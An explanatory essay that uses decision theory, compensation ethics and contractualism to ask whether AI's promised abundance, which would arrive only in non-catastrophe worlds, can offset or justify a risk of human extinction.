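# AI gains that arrive only in non-catastrophe worlds, and whether they can offset extinction risk

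## When AI's promised gains would be paid and when they would not

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could make everyone far richer and healthier, but also that there is some chance it will kill everyone. In 2023 Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

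A person can reasonably expect AI to bring large benefits and also think it might cause a catastrophe. These expectations are awkward to combine because the two occur in different outcomes. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to draw the income or take the medicine. So when someone uses the benefits to justify the risk, it matters a good deal what those benefits could do for the people who might die. Some terms from economics and decision theory help here, and they are easiest to explain with the example of a house.

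### States of the world and payments that depend on them

At the start of a year, a homeowner does not know whether the house will burn down before the year ends. Either there will be a fire or there will not, and economists call each possibility a *state of the world*. Strictly, a state is a complete description of how everything turns out, down to the weather, but when analysing a particular decision we can group together states that differ only in ways irrelevant to it.

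A *state-contingent payment* arrives only if a particular state occurs. Fire insurance pays out only if the house burns, and a lottery only if the ticket wins. Insurance is useful because the money arrives in the same state as the loss.

Suppose a neighbour wants to store fireworks in the shed next door and offers the homeowner $50,000 at the end of the year if the house is still standing. This payment is also state-contingent, but it arrives in the opposite state from an insurance payout. If the fireworks go off and destroy the house, the neighbour owes nothing. Doubling the offer to $100,000 would make it more attractive at the start of the year, but the homeowner would still receive nothing if the house burned down.

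Whether such an offer is a good one can therefore depend on when we judge it. We can judge it *ex ante*, by the chances alone, before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by how things turn out for each person. The fireworks deal might be a good one ex ante and still leave this homeowner, ex post, with no house and no money.

The usual way to make an ex ante judgement precise is to calculate *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone, and expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the homeowner assigns 100 to the house as it is, 103 to the house plus $50,000, and 40 to a burnt house with no payment, and that only the fireworks could start a fire. If the chance of a fire is 1 per cent, accepting the deal has an expected utility of 0.99 × 103 + 0.01 × 40, or about 102.4. Refusing has a utility of 100, so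 the deal is worth taking. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected utility of accepting falls to 96.7 and the homeowner should refuse.

Utility is different from money. Someone who is already comfortable may get little from another $50,000, which is why the figure above rises only from 100 to 103. The homeowner will end the year with a utility of either 103 or 40, and the expected utility of 102.4 summarizes those prospects for someone who doesn't yet know which it will be.

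### What developers promise, and in which outcome

Elon Musk, whose companies SpaceX and Tesla build AI systems and robots, talks mostly about income and cheap goods. According to Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, he predicts that machines will make work optional and goods so cheap that "money won't matter in 2036", and that governments will pay their citizens a "universal high income". He has said he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax", though The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* also reports his view that money will be irrelevant within a decade. Ibrahim doubts that anyone can forecast such things. Royle reports that she hopes for progress on disease, extreme weather and industrial waste, with benefits that reach beyond the few people who run the AI companies.

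In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) looks back on an earlier essay in which he suggested that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. He describes that essay as the dream of a civilization that had already come through its dangerous period, "where the risks had been addressed". The gains therefore depend on people surviving that period. So does longer life, which some economists regard as the most important gain in this context.

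Musk has gone further and weighed the gains directly against the risk. In the July 2026 interview *Elon Musk on AI*, The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Musk replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he could see no way to stop AI's momentum. Even if there were a stop button, he said, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was incredible abundance for all.

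Part of this answer is the claim that nobody can stop AI anyway, and if that were true, there would be little point in comparing gains with risks. The remark about the button does compare them, but it is a weaker argument than it may sound, because a risk may not be worth taking even when the most likely outcome is good. A homeowner who faces a 10 per cent chance of fire will most likely keep the house, but on the figures above should still turn the fireworks down. To defend leaving the button alone, Musk would need to say how good the abundance would be, how bad extinction would be, and how probable each is.

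Altman instead draws the line at the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. He told Politico in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes clear that he meant hacks, scams and misuse. A few weeks earlier, he had called such a loss of control "unacceptable" in a post quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026).

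Extinction is a much larger harm than a scam, and it also leaves no one to compensate. Most people who lose their savings to an AI-assisted fraud will still be alive when the cheap goods and new medicines arrive. They can share in the gains, and a government could use some of the gains to repay them. As with insurance, the harm and the benefit can occur in the same state of the world. But the promised abundance would arrive only if extinction did not happen, so as an offset to extinction it looks much more like the neighbour's $50,000.

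### How likely the catastrophe is

Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) range from 99.99 per cent, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that the danger is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Musk's figure there is around 20 per cent, Amodei's is 10 to 25 per cent, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, is 10 to 20 per cent. Ibrahim says only that the risk is "not zero", and Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. The estimates differ partly because some people count only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

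The worked examples from here on use 10 per cent, a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not as a forecast.

### The choice as a table

Suppose that people must decide whether to build advanced AI before they know whether it would cause a catastrophe. A *catastrophe world* is an outcome in which AI kills everyone or permanently removes people's control over their future. A *non-catastrophe world* is one in which people build advanced AI and neither happens. For simplicity, the table covers only extinction and omits the case in which people survive but lose control.

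Let existing life have a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Let *b* be the total value that successful AI would add to existing life through income, cheap goods, cures and extra years of life.

| | Catastrophe (AI would kill everyone if people built it) | No catastrophe (AI would be safe if people built it) |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 0 | 1 + *b* |
| **Do not build** | 1 | 1 |

The gain *b* appears only in the top right-hand cell. A developer who promises larger cheques or better medicine raises the number in that cell but does not change the other three, so the 0 stays at 0 however large *b* is. Sharing the gains more fairly changes only how the people in that cell divide *b* among themselves.

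Gains that arrive only if catastrophe is avoided can still give building AI a higher expected utility than not building, if they are large enough. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, building has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (1 + *b*), compared with 1 for not building. If *b* is 0.5, so that successful AI makes life half as good again, the expected utility of building is 1.35. If *b* is only 0.05, it is 0.945, and building is the worse choice.

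The numbers are crude. Economists often use 0 for extinction, but this is a convention, and another number would work as well provided that life scored higher than death. The 1s in the bottom row stand for life without advanced AI, in which people would still face disease, war and whatever else safe AI might have helped prevent. The 0 also ignores anything people enjoy before the catastrophe. Some adjustments for these limitations may matter, but they do not by themselves move *b* into the left-hand column.

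### Two early statements of the point

Andrew Critch and David Krueger made this observation in 2020, before the current round of promises. Their paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, is a long survey of technical research that might help humanity survive AI. They write at the start that AI could alleviate poverty, automate medical research, speed up clean energy and enhance human thinking. If the people who develop AI take care to distribute these benefits fairly to all of humanity, human welfare could improve drastically and permanently. They add in the next sentence that any extinction event would mean that "humanity ceases or fails to ever enjoy these marvelous benefits".

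The words "ceases or fails" cover two cases. The catastrophe might cut off some benefits that people already enjoy, or it might kill people before the benefits begin. The passage starts with the hope of fair distribution, which extinction would defeat however good the distribution would have been. Critch and Krueger use this point to explain why researchers should try to steer away from extinction. They do not ask whether a large enough benefit could justify the risk.

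They also quote a 2016 survey that presents the good and bad outcomes as alternatives in much the same way. Machine-learning researchers divided their probability among five possible long-run results of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 20 per cent for an "extremely good" result and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

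In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones suggests that AI could raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, and that it may pose greater risks than nuclear weapons. He calls these possibilities "correlated", meaning that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same state of the world in which it could greatly raise living standards.

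Jones uses "state of the world" to mean something broader than a final outcome: a situation in which AI has turned out to be very powerful. That situation can end in more than one way, so the gains and the catastrophe can belong to the same state even though they never occur together.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that AI stays fairly weak, in which case it brings small gains and kills nobody. Otherwise it becomes very powerful, with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and an 80 per cent chance of bringing large gains. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 10 per cent, and the overall chance of large gains is 40 per cent. If people learn that AI has become very powerful, both chances double, to 20 per cent and 80 per cent. This is the correlation Jones has in mind. But if the catastrophe then happens, the chance of large gains drops to zero, because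 the large gains come only if AI does not kill everyone.

This means one should be wary of changing *b* in the table while holding the risk fixed. Keeping a promise of modest gains might take only modest AI, but keeping a promise to end scarcity or most disease would probably take very powerful AI. By Jones's reasoning, that is the kind most likely to put people in the cell where they get nothing.

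## The argument and three meanings of "offset"

The table suggests a quick argument against building advanced AI. If *b* never appears in the catastrophe column, it seems that no amount of *b* can make up for the 0 there, and that nobody has the right to expose other people to it. The argument has the following steps.

1. People receive the gains only in non-catastrophe worlds.
2. People suffer the loss only in catastrophe worlds.
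3. A gain offsets a loss only if it reaches the person who bears the loss, in the outcome where they bear it.
4. So the gains do not offset the loss.
5. Nobody may impose a risk on others if nothing offsets the loss it threatens.

Premises 1 and 2 restate the table. Step 4 follows from premises 1 to 3. Together, step 4 and premise 5 imply that AI developers may not expose other people to the risk of catastrophe.

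None of these steps includes a probability. If they were sound, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would be as unacceptable as a 10 per cent risk, and a cure for cancer would justify the risk no more than a slightly faster phone would. That is a reason to doubt one of the premises.

Opponents of rapid AI development need not argue this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky warns in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that if people rush to reap the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), "we get nothing, and worse than nothing". His warning does not need premise 3, because he also thinks that rushing would probably kill everyone, leaving few non-catastrophe worlds where people could enjoy the benefits.

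### Compensating, outweighing and justifying

The argument works only if its key word means the same thing in every line, and "offset" can mean at least three things.

"Offset" can mean *compensating* the person who loses. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's standard definition, on which something fully compensates a person for a loss if it makes them no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

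"Offset" can also mean *outweighing* the loss. A gain outweighs a possible loss if it is large and likely enough to make the gamble better overall, whether or not anyone compensates the losers. Or it can mean *justifying* the act to the people at risk, by giving them a good enough reason why someone else is permitted to endanger them.

A benefit can offset a risk in one sense but not another, as with the neighbour's fireworks. At a 1 per cent chance of fire, the $50,000 outweighed the risk but could not compensate the homeowner for a burnt house. And if the neighbour had filled the shed without asking, the homeowner could reasonably object even though the odds were good.

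### Fire insurance and lottery tickets

Premise 3 is plausible as a claim about compensation. Fire insurance can compensate a homeowner because it pays out in the world where the house burns down.

In a more elaborate example from Endörfer, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Everyone who lives under the flight paths runs a one-in-a-million risk of such an injury. One scheme would pay anyone hit by debris $500,000, which Endörfer stipulates is full compensation. Another would give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing more. The schemes have the same expected value, since a millionth of $500,000 is 50 cents, but Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell the injured Jeb that his 50 cents had settled the matter.

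The advance payment does reach Jeb in the world where he loses his arm, but it is far too small to compensate him. So premise 3 gives only a necessary condition for compensation. The payment must arrive in the outcome where the loss occurs, and it must also be large enough. The promised gains from AI don't meet the first requirement, because they don't arrive in the worlds where catastrophe occurs.

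Suppose instead that a $1 lottery ticket gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of $2,000. Nearly everyone who buys one loses the dollar, and nobody repays them. But a buyer who knew the odds has no complaint afterwards, and buying the ticket may well have been sensible. The prize can outweigh the price even though the losers never receive it, so premise 3 is false as a general rule about outweighing.

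Strangely, the rule would also count against not building AI, for the same reason that it counts against building it. Not building AI loses *b* in the no-catastrophe column, and it prevents AI from killing everyone only in the catastrophe column. Because the rule lets a gain count against a loss only within the same outcome, survival in one column could not make up for the loss of *b* in the other.

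Missing out on a gain may be less serious than losing what one already has, especially when one person is choosing for another. But that is a further claim about how to treat people, and it does not follow from the gains and extinction occurring in different worlds.

### Whether extinction is an exception

Premise 3 may be wrong about dollars but right about catastrophes. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* examines a judgement of this kind. Expected utility theory includes a *continuity axiom*, which implies that a high enough chance of even a small improvement can justify risking any outcome, however bad. Suppose society is already fantastic, and a gamble would either give one person an extra minute of happy life or cause an existential catastrophe. The axiom implies that some probability of success short of certainty would make the gamble just as good as leaving society alone,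 but many people would refuse it at any odds.

A defender of the axiom can point out that people often risk death for very little, for instance by going back across a road for a dropped £5 note. Stefánsson replies that this doesn't show that refusing such risks would be irrational, but he has a different argument that makes refusal harder to defend.

Suppose a planner would accept a small enough risk of a slightly worse outcome in return for a good enough chance of a slightly better one. Suppose also that whenever the bad result of a gamble becomes slightly worse, a higher chance of the good result can compensate. If the bad result then worsens in small steps until it is extinction, there is still some gamble the planner would accept at every step, including the last. To avoid this conclusion, the planner has to say that at some threshold a slight worsening turns an outcome into a catastrophe,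 and that no improvement in the odds can compensate for that step.

Stefánsson shows that one can hold this view without contradiction. One version permits a risk of catastrophe only for a sufficiently large gain. His example has ten ranked outcomes, only the worst of which is catastrophic, and the gain must span at least seven ranks. A planner at the third-worst outcome might therefore accept some risk for a chance of the best, but a planner at the fourth-worst would not. He finds it too extreme to say that no gain could justify any chance of catastrophe.

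The version with a minimum gain seems reasonable for someone who would never risk extinction for a better phone but might risk it to end most disease. But this version doesn't support premise 3, because it depends on the size of the gain, not on which outcome contains it.

If gains in one outcome can count against losses in another, whether AI is worth the risk depends on the numbers, and it may not be. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent social planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a risk of extinction that seems almost negligible. The share is particularly large when the planner cares a lot about the future and AI would bring fast growth.

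Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a simpler example. A taxi driver offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The offer is absurd because five minutes is too little to justify that risk, not because the passengers would enjoy the five minutes only if they survived. If one of them were having a heart attack, the same jump might be worth considering.

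### The patient and the forced player

Suppose a patient has an illness that will kill them in a year. An operation has a five-in-six chance of curing them and giving them twelve more years, and a one-in-six chance of killing them during surgery. Their life expectancy is ten years with the operation and one year without it. They benefit only if they survive, and nobody can compensate them if they die, but it would still be reasonable to accept. An uncompensated loss can therefore be worth risking even when the loss is death, rather than a dollar as in the lottery.

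Suppose that a kidnapper seizes someone with the same illness and forces them to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. The prize for surviving is the cure. Like the patient, the player has a one-in-six chance of immediate death and a five-in-six chance of twelve more years. Any calculation based only on these outcomes and their probabilities must give the two gambles the same value. But the surgeon has done nothing wrong, while the kidnapper has done something terrible.

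Unlike the player, the patient consented. The surgeon also could not provide the benefit without the danger, whereas the kidnapper already had the cure and could have handed it over. A larger prize would improve the player's prospects without removing either objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) similarly argues that an ethical theory has to distinguish risks people take voluntarily from risks others impose on them, and that it cannot do so if it treats a risk as only a set of outcomes and their probabilities.

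People usually imagine Russian roulette with a healthy player, who has much more to lose than the kidnapper's victim. That makes the game a bad bet as well as an imposition, and it helps to separate these two faults when comparing AI to it. Fortune (2026) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says that governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". This is partly a complaint about who is making the decision. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers the comparison with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is a point about the odds. Both could be right, since the kidnapper's victim is fatally ill and is also being forced to play.

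The kidnapper could hand over the cure without the danger, and AI companies may be in a similar position. Yudkowsky argues that ordinary biomedical research and narrowly focused AI could produce many of the cures without superintelligence. If so, AI companies would be imposing a danger that isn't needed to get the benefit.

### Premise 5 without premise 3

If "offset" means compensation, premise 3 is plausible but premise 5 is much too strict. Endörfer counts death as a harm that nobody can compensate, so the premise would forbid people from imposing any risk of death on one another. He discusses the rule that lets ambulances ignore normal traffic laws. Suppose speeding ambulances kill one person but save two who would otherwise have died. Nobody can compensate the person they kill, yet the rule seems acceptable.

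Compensation can also fail to make an act permissible. In another of Endörfer's cases, someone aims a revolver with bullets in five of its six chambers at another person's legs, pulls the trigger once and promises to pay in full for any injury. That is plainly wrong, even if the payment is very generous.

If "offset" means outweighing, premise 5 becomes much more reasonable, since it forbids imposing gambles that are worse overall than leaving things alone. But premise 3 is then false, so step 4 does not follow. If "offset" means justifying, premise 5 is close to true by definition, but premise 3 has no obvious support. The ambulance rule seems justifiable to the people it endangers, even though the person who dies gets nothing in return. So the argument does not succeed as it stands on any of these readings.

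Its conclusion could still be true for other reasons. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. His principle is about outweighing. It could rule out a 10 per cent risk of extinction if the evidence for the benefits were weak, regardless of which outcome they arrived in.

A stricter rule would set a ceiling on the risk itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that the benefits of AI could justify the risks only if the risks were negligible, for example below 0.001 per cent per century, because extinction is permanent and would affect everyone, unlike the side effects of a new drug. With eight billion people alive, a 0.001 per cent chance of killing everyone still amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Häggström reports that the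 computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2 per cent, a limit Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter". That limit is 2,000 times higher, although it applies to continued AI development as a whole and not to each century. Such ceilings at least make the probability matter, but their supporters need to justify the level they choose.

Rights offer another way to defend premise 5. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers think people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. Such a right cannot be absolute, or nobody could drive through a town without the consent of everyone who lived there. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, takes it as clear that we may impose some risks on a person only with her consent, and others without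 it.

It is hard to say which risks are which. One suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people may exchange risks on fair terms. Drivers, for example, may endanger each other because each may impose the same risk and both are better off in a society with cars. Advanced AI does not fit this model easily, because a few companies create the danger and most of the people who would die have no comparable risk to impose in return. Any fair exchange would have to rest on the benefits those people received.

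### Repeated gambles

A rule against risking extinction might also follow from considering many gambles together. Suppose people accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction because the gains seem worth it, then accept another for the same reason, and so on. The chance of surviving ten such gambles is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. The chance of surviving fifty is about half of one per cent.

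Lower risks take longer to cause ruin, but Taleb and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that someone who keeps taking small "one-off" risks of ruin will eventually go bust with probability 1. If each risk is one in 10,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 of them is 37 per cent. Häggström applies the point to AI companies. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for one new model, it would seem acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's models as well. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

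An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, uses this to argue for refusing now. It imagines playing Russian roulette a hundred times in a row for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 83 million. The essay argues that people who keep accepting "worthwhile" risks of extinction will almost certainly go extinct, so they have to draw a line somewhere. It concludes that they must draw it now, because if they wait, they can use the same reason to put it off each time.

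The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Always accepting such gambles is fatal, but someone who accepts a single 10 per cent gamble and then stops has a 90 per cent chance of survival. They may also have good reason to stop, because a rich and healthy society has less to gain from another gamble.

Suppose that life now has a utility of 1 and that no amount of abundance could raise it above 2. Utility with a ceiling like this is *bounded*. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worth taking only if success would raise utility by at least a ninth, and utility can rise by that much only six times before it reaches the ceiling. Six gambles would leave a 53 per cent chance of survival, so the risk would still be high, but extinction would be far from certain.

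Without a ceiling on value, there may never be a reason to stop gambling. In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) recalls asking the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt strongly that one should be risk-neutral about social welfare. On that view one should keep playing, because each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, based on roughly a 0.12 per cent chance of 1,024 Earths and a 99.88 per cent chance of none.

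Someone who accepts this reasoning won't object to repetition, because the whole series has a higher expected value than refusing to play. Many people will prefer to reject the reasoning, but that has an unwelcome consequence too. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describes someone with a year left to live, who can swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 chance of ten years of life and a 0.001 chance of immediate death. The swap looks very attractive, and so does a second one that offers a 0.999 chance of a hundred years. But after 5,000 such swaps, the chance of still being alive is below 1 per cent. To avoid accepting odds that low, the person must at some point turn down a vastly longer life because of a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it sometimes avoids small risks however large the possible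 gain, and "reckless" if it sometimes accepts almost certain disaster for a small chance of a large enough gain.

All of these calculations assume that one gamble leaves the later risks unchanged, but AI might change them. A commenter on the LessWrong essay objects that success with AI need not be "another draw out of the extinction urn", because it could bring lasting safety. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year from other causes, which gives a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. If people instead accept a one-time 10 per cent risk of extinction from AI, and success cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving the century rises to 81 per cent.

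Bostrom summarizes two models of this kind. Binder weighs the background risk that accumulates while people wait against the one-off risk of introducing superintelligence. In Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth can shorten a dangerous period and improve long-run survival even if it raises near-term risk, because richer societies can spend more on safety. Aaronson defends his 2 per cent similarly, by appealing to the hope that AI will save humanity from other threats.

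The LessWrong essay makes an exception for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction, and another for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction, such as permanent global tyranny. Whether the first exception applies depends on how large the other extinction risks are. If they add up to 10 per cent or less, AI that carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction cannot improve the chance of survival, even if success would remove all the others. The commenter who raised the objection thought that the risk of literal extinction from anything other than AI was vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, and favoured a coordinated global pause. Cheap goods and a universal high income would count towards the first exception only if they made people safer, for example by paying for better precautions.

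## Compensation for a risk of death, and what extinction removes

Governments build roads, dams and power stations knowing that the work will probably kill someone. Economists assess whether such projects are worthwhile, sometimes by treating money as compensation for a risk of death. If that is legitimate, AI developers could similarly argue that future abundance would compensate everyone for a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

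Under the standard of full compensation in Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the victim must end up no worse off than they would have been without the harm. A driver who wrecks someone's bicycle can meet this standard by buying an equally good one and paying for the inconvenience, but a driver who kills the cyclist cannot meet it.

Nozick considers a system that lets people harm others as long as they fully compensate them afterwards. He observes that if nothing can compensate for some injuries, such a system would in effect forbid them, since nobody could meet the condition. He also doubts that compensation is enough even when it is possible. Suppose a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that if he does he will pay you $2,000, which would fully compensate you for the injury. You would probably spend the month anxious. If anyone were allowed to do this,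 many people whose arms were never broken would be anxious too, and nobody would compensate them for their fear. People can also fear an AI catastrophe that never happens. Developers could in principle compensate them for that fear, because they would still be alive.

### Pricing the risk instead of the death

In *cost-benefit analysis*, an economist adds up a project's gains and losses in money. Broome's *Trying to Value a Life* (1978) treats this as a test of whether the winners can compensate the losers. We ask the losers for the smallest sum that would fully compensate them, and the winners for the largest sum they would pay. If drivers would pay $30 million for a new tunnel, and people living nearby would accept $20 million for the noise, the drivers could pay the residents and still be $10 million ahead. Nobody would then be worse off, so the tunnel is a good thing.

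This assumes that the drivers actually pay. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that it was enough if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never did. Broome (2022) says in *How to value a person's life* that neither offered any real argument for this. A payment that nobody makes is not compensation in Nozick's sense.

Now suppose the tunnel will also kill one of the residents. In Broome's simplest case, the person would die at once and could not leave money to anyone, so money would be no use to them and no sum would be enough. The death therefore counts as an infinite cost, and the tunnel fails the test however many people it would help. Broome thinks this cannot be right, since a project might spare millions of people great suffering while killing one.

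The infinite cost is a fact about money and does not mean that life is infinitely valuable. Broome compares measuring harms in money to measuring them in roses. Perhaps no number of roses would compensate someone for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that a fine day has infinite value.

The economist E. J. Mishan had proposed a way round the problem in 1969. When a government approves a tunnel, it rarely knows who will die, only that the work will slightly raise the risk for many people, and people do accept finite sums for small risks. If a million residents each face an extra one-in-a-million risk, and each would accept $5 for it, Mishan would count the cost as $5 million. That figure is finite, even though on average one resident will still die.

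Porat and Tabbach (2010), in *Risk of Death*, give a simple formula for the sum a person would accept. Suppose someone values being alive at $1 million, apart from anything they buy, and also has $4 million to spend. Every dollar is worth the same to them while they live, and money is worth nothing to them once they are dead. Refusing the risk is therefore worth $5 million to them. If they accept a risk *q* of death in return for a payment *c*, they have a 1 − *q* chance of enjoying $5 million plus *c*. The two options are equally good when

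(1 − *q*) × ($5 million + *c*) = $5 million, which gives *c* = $5 million × *q* / (1 − *q*).

| Risk of death | Smallest acceptable payment |
|---|---|
| One in a million | $5 |
| 10 per cent | about $556,000 |
| 50 per cent | $5 million |
| 90 per cent | $45 million |
| 99 per cent | $495 million |
| 100 per cent | no sum is enough |

A 90 per cent risk of death is nine times as great as a 10 per cent risk, but the payment people require to accept it is 81 times as large. As Broome explains in the 2022 lecture, the higher the risk, the less likely people are to live to spend the money, so they require more of it.

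Extra pay for a dangerous job, like AI's promised gains, benefits people only if they survive. For a worker to accept a 10 per cent risk of death, the pay has to be worth a ninth of everything they already have to live for. AI's gains would likewise have to raise utility by a ninth to make a 10 per cent risk of extinction worth taking. If Mishan is right that such payments cover the cost of the deaths a project causes, a developer could argue the same for large enough gains from AI.

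### The names in the sealed box

Broome argues that Mishan's method takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose a computer has worked out whom a project would kill and has sealed their names in a box. The project would kill the same people whether or not officials open the box before they decide. But it will fail the test if they open the box, because the people on the list will refuse any sum, and pass if they leave it shut, because everyone will accept a small payment for a small risk.

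The unfairness is clearer if the government knows who would die and keeps their names secret. Broome imagines a plan to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease. The disease is fatal without treatment, and only a government laboratory can diagnose it. If officials decide on the plan before they release the test results, they can compensate everyone cheaply, because the patients do not yet know they are ill.

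Another of his cases compares two projects. One will kill a single known person. The other will kill a thousand people out of a population of 100 million, but nobody knows which thousand. Each person in that population has a one-in-100,000 chance of death and, on the formula above, would accept $50 for it. The total compensation is $5 billion, which is less than the infinite cost of the single known death, so Mishan's method favours the project that kills a thousand people.

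Mishan's defence was that each person knows their own interests best, so economists should take the sum a person will accept for a risk as its cost. Broome replied that knowing a probability is "only a certain sort of ignorance". The people who are going to die would refuse any sum if they knew. The government does not know who they are either, but it knows that some people will die, so it cannot honestly say that the payments will leave nobody worse off.

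This is a good objection to calling the payments full compensation, but a weaker one to using them as evidence about whether a risk is worth taking. A resident who accepts $5 for a one-in-a-million risk may have made a sensible bargain, even if they are the one who dies. Broome wrote in 2022 that such sums provide useful information about how people value their lives, provided that economists allow for money being worth less to people who are rich or close to death. He would value a risk of death by multiplying the badness of the death by its probability, which doesn't require compensating anyone who dies. A one-in-10,000 risk would then be one ten-thousandth as bad as dying.

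Broome thought in 1978 that a project should go ahead if the winners can compensate the losers and do so, because it then harms nobody. If they cannot, the project may still be an improvement on balance, even though it is bad for some people, so failing this compensation test does not settle whether the project is wrong. If AI's gains cannot compensate people for extinction, then, developers cannot claim that nobody would end up worse off, but they can still argue that the gains outweigh the risk.

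### Fifty cents or $500,000

The case of Jeb, the farmer hit by aeroplane debris, depends on the same difference between paying for a risk and paying for a harm. If ten million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of injury, Endörfer's two schemes each cost $5 million. One pays everyone 50 cents in advance, and the other pays $500,000 to each person injured, of whom we should expect ten.

Endörfer uses the case against one version of *contractualism*, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. By that measure the two schemes are equally good, and if the advance payment rose to $1, everyone under the flight paths would have reason to prefer the scheme that pays in advance. But neither 50 cents nor $1 would adequately compensate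 Jeb for his injury. Endörfer calls this the *callousness objection*.

One reply is that people would still have a general duty to help Jeb. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb remains far worse off than he needs to be, and if it is worth $500,000 to him, it amounts to compensation after the injury. Another reply is that people dislike risk and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would still persuade them to take it instead, but would leave Jeb with far less than he needs.

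The objection is persuasive partly because Jeb is alive and others could easily compensate him. In the last part of the paper, Endörfer imagines that the debris kills Jeb, so no payment could answer his complaint. *Ex post* contractualists, who consider how people will end up once the harm has happened, must then compare his death with what others would lose if the flights stopped. They can allow ambulances to speed, because more people would die otherwise. But if stopping the flights would cost passengers nothing comparable to a life, contractualists of this kind should forbid them. Endörfer accepts that this is demanding, and suggests that perhaps flight paths should not cross residential areas.

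On this view, the kind of gain AI would bring matters. Cures that saved lives could be weighed against deaths from AI, but cheaper goods could not, however many people enjoyed them.

### A risk that may have no victims

Broome and Endörfer both have in mind activities that will almost certainly hurt someone. If ten million people each run a separate one-in-a-million risk, the chance that all of them escape is only about one in 22,000. A 10 per cent risk of extinction is different because everyone shares the same fate, with a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 90 per cent chance that the catastrophe kills no one.

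Suppose a sealed box for AI has a 10 per cent chance of containing the name of every living person and a 90 per cent chance of being empty. Broome's complaint that the government knows in advance that someone will die does not apply here. Officials who leave the box shut do not know whether anyone will die, and any names inside would include their own, so they are not exploiting an unlucky group whose deaths they already expect. If they opened the box, they would most likely find it empty, and people could then enjoy the gains from AI with no catastrophe to compensate for.

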